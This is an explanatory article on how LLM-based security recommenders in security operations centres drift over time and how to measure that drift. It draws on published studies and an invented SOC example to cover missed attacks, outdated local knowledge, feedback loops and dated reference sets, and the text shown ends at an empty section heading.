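# Model drift in AI security recommenders and when to return to human-only response

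## What AI security recommenders do and what drift means

A security recommender is a system built on a language model that advises an organisation's security staff about alerts and incidents. It may recommend closing an alert, escalating it to a person, investigating further or locking an account. Its users work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems, sorts alerts and responds to attacks. Drift is a change over time in the system, its inputs or the right answers that alters the quality of the recommendations. If the recommender drifts, the SOC may need to take back some or all of the work, and the urgency depends on which jobs the model was doing.

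### One alert, from detection to response

Suppose an attacker tries a few common passwords against every account in a company, a technique called password spraying, and one of them works. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the defenders' work into detection, analysis and response. Detection is mostly done by ordinary software, which raises an alert when many failed sign-ins are followed by a success. Analysis begins with triage, in which a junior analyst checks the address behind the sign-in and how much the account can reach, then decides whether to close the alert or examine it further. If the sign-in looks malicious, a more experienced analyst investigates. Response means containing the attacker, removing their access and restoring whatever they damaged, often with software that runs prepared sequences of steps.

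A language model can be used at almost any step in this path. It can summarise the sign-in records, rank the alert against the hundreds of others waiting, or close the alert. It can also recommend that the analyst reset the password or, with enough permissions, reset it itself. An analyst who reads a poor summary may notice that it doesn't fit the logs, but once the model closes an alert, nobody looks at it again unless something else draws attention to it.

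Commercial AI tools already close security alerts. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent judges whether an alert is malicious, resolves those it considers false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst. The alerts it supports include, in preview, those for accounts compromised after a password spray. Microsoft says that in most organisations, over 90% of the emails staff report as suspicious are false positives, which the agent resolves automatically. Most practitioners seem to give models less autonomy. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about security work and found that people mostly described language models as decision support, less often as part of a triage pipeline that includes a human, and only rarely as fully autonomous.

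### Copilot Guided Response, then and now

Microsoft launched Copilot Guided Response in April 2024 and, unusually for a commercial system, its builders published their error counts. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how the tool grades each incident, a group of related alerts, as a true positive, a false positive or a "benign positive" (informational), suggests actions such as isolating a machine, and shows up to five similar past incidents.

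Although the name Copilot suggests a language model, the product's triage and action advice came from random forests, an older technique that combines the votes of many decision trees. The other four of its five launch skills, including incident summaries and script analysis, did use language models. The 2024 results therefore don't directly measure how well a language model triages. Microsoft expected conditions to change, so it retrained the forests every week on recent customer data and compared each new version with its predecessor. It accepted a dip of a few percentage points because new detectors and security products kept arriving and made the scores fluctuate.

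In one region's test, the model correctly recognised 929 of 1,149 true positives (81%) and graded the other 220 (19%) as something milder. The paper calls this mistake "rare (2.4%)", but that figure is a share of all 9,160 incidents in the test, most of which were not attacks. Some of the 220 may be disputes over labels, since 170 were classed as benign positives, a category SOCs define inconsistently. These were also offline results. In live use, Microsoft showed a triage recommendation only above a 90% precision threshold, and the models covered 41% of incidents.

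The product has since changed. In June 2025, Microsoft added its TITAN threat intelligence to the triage advice (AmitZeevi, 2025, *Introducing TITAN-Powered Recommendations in Security Copilot Guided Response*). Microsoft's current guide describes cards for triage, containment, investigation and remediation, which an analyst reviews before applying. It attributes the cards to "AI and machine learning" without naming a type of model, so the 2024 figures may not apply to the current version.

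Microsoft's advice on oversight is slightly at odds with its newer agents. Its description of Copilot in Defender, the wider product, says a qualified analyst should review all recommendations, summaries and classifications before anyone acts on them, particularly for containment, remediation or escalation. An agent that resolves false alarms by itself acts on a classification before any review. Microsoft is moving further in this direction. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) reports that an Alert Triage Agent in Microsoft's new Perception platform became generally available in November 2026, though security teams must still approve high-impact actions.

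### Analysts with a general chat model

Many analysts instead use a general-purpose model in a browser window, and the best record of this use is the queries they send. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The model had no access to the internet or the SOC's internal systems, so analysts had to paste in any outside information it needed.

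In the largest group of queries, 31%, analysts asked about commands, such as what an unfamiliar line in a log does. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. Three quarters of the 532 conversations with more than one step had only two or three queries. Daily use rose from fewer than 10 queries in the first summer to over 30 in early 2024, although participation was voluntary and one enthusiast sent about 600 of the total.

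Analysts made the decision about the alert themselves. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, they preferred evidence and context to support their own judgement. The researchers categorised the analysts' questions but did not grade the answers, so the study doesn't show how often GPT-4 was right. If the model had got worse at explaining commands during those ten months, an analyst would still have judged each alert before any harm was done, which gives some protection but only if the analyst notices the errors.

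GPT-4 in a browser is also an old arrangement by now. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a later one, an agentic assistant that the researchers built, put into a working SOC and observed in use while working there as analysts. Practitioners are still cautious about delegating to the newer tools. Most of the 25 SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for repetitive tasks such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis.

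### An invented SOC

The following invented example illustrates how a fall in the recommender's quality affects a SOC. The SOC receives 2,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks. The recommender closes 1,600 alerts and passes the other 400 to people, who have time to review 500.

Recall is the share of real attacks that the recommender escalates. At 95% recall it escalates 19 of the 20 and closes one unseen. At 80% it escalates 16 and closes four. If the model still closes 1,600 alerts in both cases, the day looks like this:

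| Per day | Recall 95% | Recall 80% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real attacks passed to people | 19 | 16 |
| Real attacks closed unseen | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms passed to people | 381 | 384 |
| Closed alerts that were harmless | 99.94% | 99.75% |
| All alerts sorted correctly | 80.9% | 80.6% |

Missed attacks quadruple while overall accuracy falls by 0.3 percentage points. The analysts' queue stays the same length and contains three more false alarms, which no one would notice.

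The cause is the base rate, the share of all alerts that are real attacks, which here is 1%. When attacks are this rare, harmless alerts dominate almost every total, including the queue, where 381 of the 400 escalated alerts are false alarms even with the better model. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-positive rate as false alarms divided by all harmless alerts, which gives 381 out of 1,980, or about 19%. Real base rates can be far lower. The survey cites measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate the invented SOC would see one attack every five days, and it would take months to learn whether recall had fallen.

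Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the recommender reports 99.9% confidence in each alert it closes, and that confidence is accurate, about 1.6 of the 1,600 alerts closed on an average day should be attacks. One missed attack a day is reasonably consistent with that rate, but four a day over several weeks is too many. Calibration matters wherever a SOC uses a confidence cut-off to decide which recommendations to accept, because a cut-off chosen when the confidence scores were accurate lets through more mistakes once the scores become too high.

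The invented SOC also has 100 spare reviews a day. It couldn't do without the model for long, because its staff can read only 500 of the 2,000 alerts. Real teams are often stretched already. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, report from Microsoft's internal measurements that organisations can see up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them.

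### What changes when a system drifts

Write x for everything the recommender sees about a case (the alert, the logs, any attached context) and y for the right answer. P(x) is the mix of inputs: how often each kind of case turns up. P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer when the input is x. It is a probability because the same evidence can come from an attacker one day and an administrator the next. Finally, let q(y|x) be the chance that the system gives answer y when shown x. The expected share of wrong answers is then

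error = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) · [1 − q(y|x)]

and any of the three terms can move.

A change in P(x) alone can make a recommender miss many more attacks. Suppose the invented SOC's recommender catches every password attack but only three quarters of attacks that steal session tokens, the small files that keep a user signed in. On a day with 16 password attacks and 4 token thefts, it catches 16 + 3 = 19, or 95%. If attackers switch to 4 password attacks and 16 token thefts, it catches 4 + 12 = 16, or 80%, even though it handles each kind of attack as well as before.

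An alert that a remote-support program has started on a laptop shows how P(y|x) can change. While the company's helpdesk uses that program, the alert is nearly always harmless. Once the helpdesk switches to another product, the same alert probably means an intruder, and a model that keeps closing it is probably wrong. If the SOC had included the list of approved programs in x, the input would have changed too, and the model would have had a chance of getting it right. Whether a change belongs to P(x) or P(y|x) therefore depends partly on what the system can see, and better context can fix some drift in P(y|x).

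The changes come from three sources, the most obvious being attackers. Microsoft (2026) reports that a campaign using the phishing kit EvilTokens lasted about fourteen days a year earlier, while comparable recent activity took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. A recommender tuned to the slower campaign would receive a different pattern of alerts, and advice to wait for more evidence, which was sensible over two weeks, could be wrong within an hour.

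Provider changes are changes that the company running the hosted model makes to the model, its safeguards or its serving software, announced or not. They affect q(y|x) even when the SOC has changed nothing. The effect can be considerable. In the 2026 paper, Freitas and Gharib tested an agent that searches incidents for hidden malicious activity. Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.66 with GPT-4.1 to 0.78 with GPT-5.4. A SOC can't assume that every change will be an improvement. The designers wrapped each model call in fixed formats and automatic checks, partly to limit drift across models. These checks catch malformed answers but can miss wrong answers that are well formed.

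It is harder to notice when local data and instructions go out of date. Organisations can upload their own guidelines to steer Guided Response, and only a security administrator or higher can upload, approve or delete the files, according to Microsoft's *Customize incident responses for your organization*. The Security Alert Triage Agent can also store analysts' corrections on reported emails as lessons and apply them to similar cases later. A rule that a contractor's messages are safe may be correct when written but dangerous after the contract ends. In the remote-support example, the instructions also became outdated when circumstances changed.

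### Errors and variation without drift

A single missed attack is weak evidence of drift. At 95% recall, the hypothetical SOC should expect to miss one attack a day, and any one of these may turn out to be just a hard case.

Singh and colleagues point out that a language model can also produce different outputs from identical prompts, depending on how it is deployed. If a recommender escalates the same alert in nine runs out of ten, the tenth run is an error but not drift, because q(y|x) is still 90%. A fall to six in ten would be drift if it held over enough runs to rule out chance.

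Daily totals also vary by chance. If each of the 20 attacks independently has a 5% chance of slipping through, four or more will do so on about 1.6% of days, or roughly six days a year, even without drift. If recall did fall to 80%, about 7% of days would still have no more than one miss. Both calculations assume that somebody eventually discovers every missed attack, which may not hold if the SOC has stopped reading its closed alerts.

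## How new attacks and outdated local knowledge make recommendations worse

A security recommender can miss an attack because nothing like it appeared in the data used to build the system. It can also miss a familiar attack because its information about the organisation is out of date. Either mistake can come with high stated confidence, and people will then not review it if the SOC sends them only uncertain cases.

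### How an unfamiliar attack receives a confident benign verdict

Path traversal is an attack on websites in which the attacker puts sequences such as ../ into a web address or form field to read files on the server outside the folder that the site serves. Suppose a company has trained a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, on ordinary web requests and several other kinds of attack, but never on path traversal.

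During training, the classifier learns to give high scores to features of the attacks in its data, such as script tags or fragments of database commands. A score isn't yet a probability, so the developers fit a recalibration map. They take a separate set of labelled requests, check how often each score belonged to an attack, and convert scores to probabilities accordingly. If attacks and ordinary requests carry equal weight overall, a request with score s gets the probability

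p(s) = a(s) / (a(s) + b(s))

where a(s) is the share of known attacks that score near s, and b(s) is the share of ordinary requests that do.

Suppose 1% of known attacks and 20% of ordinary requests fall in a middle band of scores. The map converts any score in that band to a 4.8% probability of attack (0.01 / 0.21). A traversal request contains no script tag or database command, so it may well land in the same band. If 40% of traversal attacks did, the correct probability that a request in the band was a traversal attack rather than an ordinary request would be 67% (0.40 / 0.60). The map still returns 4.8% because the developers had no traversal attacks when they fitted it, so a SOC that closes every alert under 5% would dismiss these attacks.

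This procedure doesn't measure whether a request is unfamiliar. It places every request on a scale from ordinary to attack, even one that resembles neither. In the earlier error formula, q(y|x) was poor for traversal from the start, and the mistakes begin when attackers start using traversal, which changes P(x). This explanation fits a chat model less exactly, because a model that writes its verdict in prose has no such map unless the SOC adds one.

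### Seven attack families, withheld one at a time

*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, November 2026) measured how often this happens when a fast model reads every web request and closes most of them, while a slower system or a person examines only what the fast model escalates. The researchers withheld each of seven families of web attack in turn from the training data, the recalibration data and the data used to set cut-offs, then tested the models on the withheld family.

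The ordinary traffic came from a public recording of people using 692 real websites. The software that came with the attack collection sent every attack to the same address, so a classifier that couldn't see the attack string could still separate attacks from ordinary traffic perfectly. To fix this, the researchers inserted each attack string into a real request, in place of a value such as a search term. The same classifier then did no better than chance.

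Any model can catch every attack by escalating everything, so the researchers chose a score cut-off for each model that escalated 5% of the ordinary requests in the calibration data. The table gives the percentage of each withheld family that four of the systems escalated.

| Withheld family | Jev | Clef | ModernBERT | Core Rule Set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-site scripting | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
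| Path traversal | 99 | 98 | 56 | 86 |
| Command execution | 98 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| SQL injection | 99 | 99 | 94 | 81 |
| Log4Shell | 100 | 99 | 82 | 100 |
| XML external entities | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Shellshock | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

ModernBERT is a small language model with 149 million parameters. The researchers trained it on the known attack families, and its column shows the average of three training runs. Jev, from TypeSafe, and Clef, from Cloudflare, are hosted models that take an input and a fixed question about it and return a probability. The researchers asked whether the request was an attempt to attack the web application, and they did not train either model further. The OWASP Core Rule Set is a public collection of hand-written filtering rules.

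ModernBERT had trouble mainly with path traversal. It escalated 99.8% of the traversal requests when traversal was among its training families but only 55.4% of the same requests when it wasn't, so the requests weren't unusually hard. It did worst on the simplest form of the attack, giving 76% of requests with plain ../ sequences an attack probability below 0.05. No ordinary request in the training data contained that sequence, so a check for novelty alone might have caught them.

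The size of the problem also varied by chance between training runs. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data, with traversal attacks withheld. Depending on the run, the model gave between 37% and 60% of traversal attacks a probability below 0.05, and escalated between 50% and 81% of them. Some attacks fall in both groups because the 5% limit depends on how requests rank against each other, and in some runs the cut-off was below 0.05. Every run escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from the known families, so a team that tested only on known attacks could not have told which runs handled traversal best or worst.

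The researchers tried two remedies, with limited success. Averaging the probabilities from all the runs raised escalation of traversal attacks to 75%, but 38% of those attacks still got a probability below 0.05. With Jev, Clef and the other untrained decision models, the researchers also tried escalating requests when rewording the question produced conflicting answers. At the same 5% limit, this caught fewer withheld attacks than using the probability alone.

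Jev and Clef escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family, but this doesn't show that they can recognise attacks they have never seen. Withholding a family from the researchers' own data doesn't remove it from a model that a provider has already trained. The attack strings have been public for years, and neither provider fully documents its training data, so the models may have seen these attacks before. The result is still relevant to a SOC that buys such a model and has no examples of a new attack itself. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried to rule out prior exposure by using T0, a model trained before the 2021 disclosure of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging library. In a preliminary check, T0 ranked the attacks below ordinary requests, so it was no use for the comparison.

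A cleaner test used nine exploits for vulnerabilities published after Jev's release in September 2026. Jev escalated all nine, and Clef escalated four of the five published after its own release. With so few exploits, Jev's result is statistically compatible with a true escalation rate as low as 66%. The exploits also belonged to known classes of attack, so the test did not cover new classes.

The 5% limit is also generous. On a site with ten million requests a day, it would allow about half a million harmless requests to be escalated daily. At a limit of 0.1%, Jev escalated 82% to 97% of the attacks in each family, and Clef escalated 68% to 91%. The ModernBERT run that had done best at the 5% limit caught 6% of traversal attacks at 0.1%.

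### Benign twins

Kisielewicz and colleagues also converted templates from a vulnerability scanner into exploits for 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026, and tested the models on them. Jev escalated 98% of these exploits and Clef 97%. However, scanner requests go to administration pages and contain random strings, so a model could flag them as strange for reasons that have little to do with the attack.

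To check, the researchers made a benign twin for each of 62 exploit requests by replacing only the attack string with a legitimate value, such as a search term or a file name. Jev escalated 37% of the twins and Clef 27%, although the cut-off allowed only 5% of ordinary traffic to be escalated. Part of their success on the exploits therefore came from the shape of the requests. Jev also responded to the attack itself, since it scored every exploit above its twin. But a cut-off chosen on normal browsing was too low for harmless requests that resemble a scanner's.

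The twins also showed a problem with retraining. When ModernBERT's training data included exploits from 2015 to 2024, it escalated 99% of the recent exploits, up from 68%, but it also escalated 89% of the twins. A classifier trained the same way but given no parameter values escalated 93% of the exploits and every twin. A SOC that retrained its recommender on last year's attacks could see the same rise in recall and believe it had fixed the drift, when the model had mostly learned to recognize scanner traffic.

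### Attacks published after the knowledge cutoff

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. One 2026 test found very little decline in performance on attacks that appeared after the cutoff. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents IntelGuard, a system that looks for malicious packages in npm and PyPI, the public libraries where programmers download JavaScript and Python code.

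IntelGuard first extracts the parts of a package that do something sensitive, such as reading files, sending data over the network or starting another program. It describes what each part does and searches for similar code in a collection built from 4,420 security reports. It then adds the closest matches, with the original analysts' explanations of why that code was harmful, to the prompt for a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Adding retrieved documents to a prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval. The model judges each part, and if it finds any part malicious, IntelGuard classifies the whole package as malicious.

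Guo and colleagues tested IntelGuard on a set that included 959 malicious Python packages they had collected, all published after January 2025. GPT-4.1-mini's knowledge cutoff is June 2024. They reported 98.31% accuracy and 98.75% recall, so IntelGuard missed about 12 of the 959. Recall was 98.50% on the main Python test, which used packages from existing collections.

The paper doesn't describe the harmless packages in the later test. Its percentages imply roughly 1,000 of them and about 21 false alarms, a false-positive rate near 2%, compared with 0.5% in the main test. False alarms may therefore have increased even though recall held up. The sample also unavoidably omits malicious packages that nobody had yet identified.

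Kisielewicz and colleagues withheld an entire family of attacks from ModernBERT, while Guo and colleagues tested IntelGuard on new packages that probably did familiar things, such as stealing passwords or downloading and running a second program. IntelGuard also had access to the code that would carry out the attack, whereas ModernBERT received only one web request. In addition, IntelGuard used a much larger general-purpose model supplied with relevant examples. Neither study varied these differences separately, so any of them could explain the gap.

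Retrieval seems to help most when an attack looks different but behaves the same. On ordinary Python packages, GPT-4o-mini without retrieval reached 96.99% accuracy, compared with IntelGuard's 99.00%. After the researchers scrambled the code, for example by replacing variable names with random letters, GPT-4o-mini missed 880 of 1,041 malicious packages and IntelGuard missed 28. IntelGuard ran on a newer model, so retrieval may not account for the whole difference. Guo and colleagues didn't test the later packages without retrieval, so it is unclear how much retrieval helped there.

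The cutoff date alone is a poor guide partly because a new attack can resemble an old one by accident. Kisielewicz and colleagues replayed Log4Shell against a version of the Core Rule Set released in June 2021, six months before the flaw became public. That version blocked every Log4Shell string placed in a request parameter, because an existing rule against shell commands happened to match the dollar sign and braces that Log4Shell uses. The rule didn't apply to request headers, the technical fields that accompany a web request, so the same rule set blocked only 2% of the strings placed there.

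Attacks seem to get harder as they move further from a model's training data, but the rate differs between models. Within each class of exploit, the share that ModernBERT escalated fell by 8.3 percentage points with each later year of publication. For Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model from 2024, it fell by 6.9 points. Both models came out before any of the exploits in this comparison, so having seen the older ones in training can't explain the decline. Jev's share fell by 2.5 points a year, which could be chance.

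These were still single tests of unchanged models on attacks with different dates. Withholding an attack family imitates the arrival of a new attack, but the change happens all at once and everything else stays constant. A SOC meets new attacks gradually and may update its system in the meantime. Time-ordered testing, which trains on earlier cases and tests on later ones, comes closer to those conditions. Only one measurement in *Escalate or Close* followed a model over time. The researchers sent Jev the same 500 requests every week from 6 October to 3 November 2026, and its probabilities moved by at most 0.010 on average. Because the requests never changed, this measurement could detect changes made by the provider but not the effect of new attacks.

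Guo and colleagues ran IntelGuard on live PyPI uploads from July to October 2025. It found 54 malicious packages that nobody had reported, and PyPI's administrators confirmed 24 of them. The other 30 had already disappeared from PyPI, and a public vulnerability database listed them as malicious. Nobody knows how many malicious packages IntelGuard missed, so the deployment doesn't show whether recall fell over those twelve weeks.

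### Old information about the organisation

A recommender can analyse an attack correctly and still give bad advice because its information about the organisation is out of date. Suppose the asset list, the organisation's record of its machines and what they do, describes a server as a test machine with no real data. Based on that entry, the recommender reasonably recommends that the SOC leave an alert on the server until morning. The advice is wrong if another team moved the customer database there in spring and nobody updated the list.

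Some attacks are almost impossible to judge without current local information. Jev did worst on authentication bypasses, which let an attacker in without a valid login. It escalated 86% of them, compared with 98% of all recent exploits. Kisielewicz and colleagues point out that a password reset request can look normal, and whether it is legitimate depends on what has already happened in the application.

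Changes in the organisation's harmless activity can also reduce recall, even when attackers do nothing new. Among the 21 websites with the most ordinary test traffic, Jev escalated none of the requests to 11, but 88% of the requests to another, whose software kept sending a stray pair of braces. Jev gave a probability above 0.5 to 92% of harmless requests in an older set of artificial web traffic, compared with 0.6% for real browsing. With the cut-off raised enough to keep to the 5% limit on the artificial traffic, Jev escalated only 10% of one withheld attack family.

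A SOC could have the same problem when its company launches an application with unusual traffic. If the team keeps the old cut-off, false alarms fill the queue, but if it raises the cut-off to reduce them, analysts miss real attacks that score no higher than the application's normal traffic.

### Superseded and conflicting documents

Retrieval can supply facts that a model could not have learned before its cutoff, such as which versions of a product contain a newly discovered flaw, but only if the search finds the right document. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, 466 true-or-false questions about specific vulnerabilities. The documents used for retrieval were mainly from 2024. Without retrieval, the model answered "false" every time, which happened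 to be right for 59.2% of the questions.

Plain retrieval, which looks for passages with a similar meaning, lowered the score to 57.6%. Adding a keyword search and a rule that favoured documents with the exact vulnerability number raised it to 72.7%. The model scored 82.8% when it received the right context in a clean format, so problems with finding and presenting documents accounted for about ten points of the remaining shortfall. In one failed case, two of the three retrieved passages concerned unrelated software, and the third described a flaw in Focus for iOS, while the question asked about Firefox for iOS. Borah and colleagues counted the model's answer of "false" as an error, but it seems defensible because Focus and Firefox are separate apps.

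The same model did much better on 103 multiple-choice questions about established types of software weakness, scoring 85.4% without retrieval and 92.2% with the improved search. Borah and colleagues also worry that adding newer material could make a model worse at handling older vulnerabilities. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they never compared answers about old vulnerabilities before and after adding new documents.

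A growing document store can also hold several versions of the same advice. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, some advisories stated that the patches fully dealt with the threat. Others warned that servers patched after a break-in could still contain web shells, small programs that let intruders back in. A recommender that retrieves only the reassuring advisory may advise the SOC to close an incident while the intruder still has access.

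Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tried to count such failures by testing general models, including GPT-5, and security-specialised models on tasks ranging from identifying an attacker to recommending a patch. Contradictions between outdated and recent evidence affected 17.53% of the dataset for the general models and 9.66% for the specialised ones. Conflicting reports about the same attack were more common, at 25.44% and 18.77% respectively. A single case could count under several headings, so the percentages can't be added to get a total failure rate.

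The researchers found the failures by comparing each answer with a reference, such as an official advisory. People inspected samples with different levels of similarity to the reference and set the ranges that counted as failures. Four language models then assigned a cause to each failure in two rounds, and people decided the cases in which the models disagreed or changed their answers. In a comparison with human annotators, the method attributed 13.86% of cases to old evidence contradicting new, and the annotators attributed 13.98%. The similar totals are reassuring, but the people and models may have picked different cases.

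Meng and colleagues also tested a remedy that ranked recent, corroborated sources higher, put dates on the evidence and instructed the models to prefer newer claims unless these were clearly weaker. Failures from outdated evidence fell to 2.55% for general models and 1.55% for specialised ones. Most of the improvement came from changing what the models retrieved. This change alone cut the general models' failures to 4.25%, whereas changing only the instructions left them at 10.45%.

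Their more general check seems less suited to old advisories. It changes details that shouldn't affect the conclusion, including dates, and treats a model's answer as unreliable if the answer changes too. A report's date shouldn't normally affect a model's conclusion about who carried out an attack, but it should strongly affect the choice between a March advisory and its June replacement. A model that ignored the date in that choice would pass the check because it overlooked a detail that should have changed its answer.

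Specialised models did worse than general models in two areas that matter for drift. Unfamiliar patterns from emerging threats caused failures in 28.26% of the dataset for specialised models, compared with 22.26% for general models. Failure to account for the local environment affected 14.29%, compared with 7.75%. Training a model more narrowly on past security data may therefore leave it less able to handle change, which would fit ModernBERT's difficulty with traversal. Like the retrieval experiment, this study compares old and new material at one point in time, so it doesn't show how quickly a working recommender gets worse as its documents age.

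### Past verdicts reused as truth

A recommender can also produce its own outdated evidence. Suppose the hypothetical SOC stores every past alert with its verdict and shows the recommender the five most similar ones whenever a new alert arrives. Nobody reads the closed alerts, so the SOC records them all as harmless.

Before attackers changed their methods, the SOC received four session-token thefts a day. The recommender escalated three and closed one. After 30 such days, the store holds 90 token thefts marked as attacks and 30 marked as harmless. If the five examples shown for the next theft are drawn at random from these 120, at least one is mislabeled about 77% of the time, and most of the five are mislabeled about 10% of the time. Each mislabeled example makes the recommender more likely to close the new theft too, and each closure adds another wrong label to the store.

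How fast this would lower recall depends on how strongly the examples influence the model, and measurements are lacking. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists feedback loops among the causes of model drift, along with changes to search indexes and configuration, but doesn't estimate the size of these effects. The SOC could weaken the loop by recording who made each verdict and keeping unreviewed closures out of the examples. Human verdicts can still pass the error on if analysts approve recommendations without checking them.

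The stored verdicts are even less suitable for measuring recall. Every attack the recommender closed is stored as a harmless alert, so the only attacks on record are those it escalated. Measured recall would therefore be 100% both on the day it closed one attack and on the day it closed four.

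## What to measure, record and agree before relying on the tool

A SOC can't tell whether its recommender has got worse unless it knows how good it was to begin with. It needs a reference set of dated cases with checked answers, which it can rerun to compare the system's current performance with its earlier performance. Stored verdicts can't provide this baseline. It is best to build the set before analysts stop reading the closed alerts, while people might still notice the misses.

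### The decisions the model influences

The SOC should start by listing each decision that the model's output can affect, who sees the output before it takes effect, and the consequences of a mistake. In the invented SOC, the model closes alerts, ranks the 400 it escalates, summarises evidence and recommends responses such as password resets. The list should include summaries because an analyst who reads "probably a routine sign-in" above the logs may check the logs less carefully.

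Each decision needs its own test, because a model can be good at one and poor at another. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the work of a large technology company's threat-intelligence team, which reads articles about attacks, picks the ones worth following up and writes reports on them. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o picked out 99% of the articles that experts had accepted. It found only 23% of the attackers' techniques when asked to label them using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. Its explanations of how attacks happened scored 3.7 out of 5 for relevance, but its profiles of the attackers scored 1.5.

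GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better, though perhaps just as unevenly. Another language model gave the marks out of five. The researchers had refined its instructions over two rounds, until it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. A SOC could grade summaries the same way, but it should also record the version of the grading model. Otherwise a change in the grader could look like a change in the recommender.

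### Building a dated reference set

Each case should contain everything the recommender would have seen at the time, including the logs, the relevant entries in the asset list and any retrieved advisories. It should also record the date, the correct answer and how someone established it. The set needs attacks of every type the SOC worries about, ordinary harmless alerts, and harmless alerts that look like attacks. It needs the last group because models escalated many of the benign twins described earlier.

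Good test cases for the recommender include incidents from before the SOC adopted it, break-ins that customers or partners reported, and exercises in which a hired team imitates attackers. Attacks that the recommender found make a poor test because it is already known to detect them.

The cases should also be as long and messy as real ones. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested how well three models extracted facts from 350 threat reports averaging 3,009 words, and reported a precision of 0.76. It lists three earlier studies that used passages of 18 to 106 words and reported 0.83 to 0.89. The tasks differed, so the gap isn't all due to length, but a recommender may do noticeably worse on hours of real logs than on short extracts.

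A person should check every answer against the original evidence, especially if a model drafted it. Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, gave ChatGPT 100 real CVE numbers (public identifiers for known software flaws) and 100 invented ones. It wrote credible-looking advisories for 96% of the real numbers and 97% of the invented ones. Of the advisories for real flaws, 95% were totally different from the official descriptions.

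The test mainly measured memory, and one person judged the results. A recommender that can search a vulnerability database should do better. But a reviewer who approved ChatGPT's answers because they looked plausible would have let nearly all of them into the reference set. It would also be sensible to add a few cases with invented identifiers, where the right response is to report that no such flaw exists.

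Each case needs a date because the right answer can change. Meng and colleagues describe threat intelligence as volatile and the evidence behind it as unstable over time. Local facts also change. In the earlier remote-support example, closing the alert was right until the helpdesk switched products. The SOC should keep the old case with its old list of approved programs and add a new case with the new list. If it overwrote the old answer, it could no longer compare the recommender's results before and after the switch.

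The recommender must not be able to look up the answers to the reference set. The SOC should keep the set out of the retrieval index and any store of past verdicts, and check whether the provider may train on the data it receives.

### Why the test cases should be the most recent

A common way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the cases, train it on most of them and test it on the rest. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that this had made Android malware detection look almost solved, with published F1 scores of up to 0.99. With a random split, a classifier can learn from a malicious app released in June and then be tested on a near-copy from May, even though in real use June's malware would not have been available in May. The paper calls this temporal bias.

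They proposed rules to prevent it and applied them to three published classifiers, using 129,000 apps spanning over three years. Every training app must be older than every test app. The harmless and malicious apps in a test must also come from the same period, since a classifier could otherwise separate them by age, for instance by their use of outdated programming interfaces.

The share of malware in the test must also match the share in real use. Pendlebury and colleagues call the error from an unrealistic mix spatial bias. At 95% recall, the invented SOC's recommender also escalates about 19% of harmless alerts. In a reference set made up half of attacks, 83% of its escalations would be correct, but on live alerts, where 1% are attacks, under 5% would be. The recommender is equally good in both cases, so a SOC that wants plenty of attacks in its reference set should recalculate precision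 for the real base rate.

A SOC that buys a hosted model usually doesn't train it but still adjusts the prompt, the examples in the prompt, the retrieval index and the confidence cut-offs. With a year of cases, it could use January to August for these adjustments and test on September to December, reporting each month separately. For each test case, it should restore the retrieval index to its state on the date of the alert, so that an incident report from October doesn't give away the answer to an alert from September.

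The model may also have seen the answers to older cases during training, so cases from after its knowledge cutoff are more informative. Mezzi and colleagues used only reports of attacks up to 2020, which the models had probably read about, and the results were still mediocre.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend a similar chronological split for systems that filter alerts, such as the earlier 70% of cases for development and the later 30% for testing. They also recommend reporting how performance declines over time. A good result shouldn't be relied on indefinitely, because *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the malware work, found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. Its software can assess a classifier over a chosen period, such as the next three months. The size of the decline in Android classifiers may not carry over to language models, but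 a shuffled reference set would overstate a security recommender's performance in the same way.

After these offline tests, the SOC can run the model on live alerts for a period, recording its output without using it. This shadow running can expose problems that old cases don't contain.

### Running each case several times

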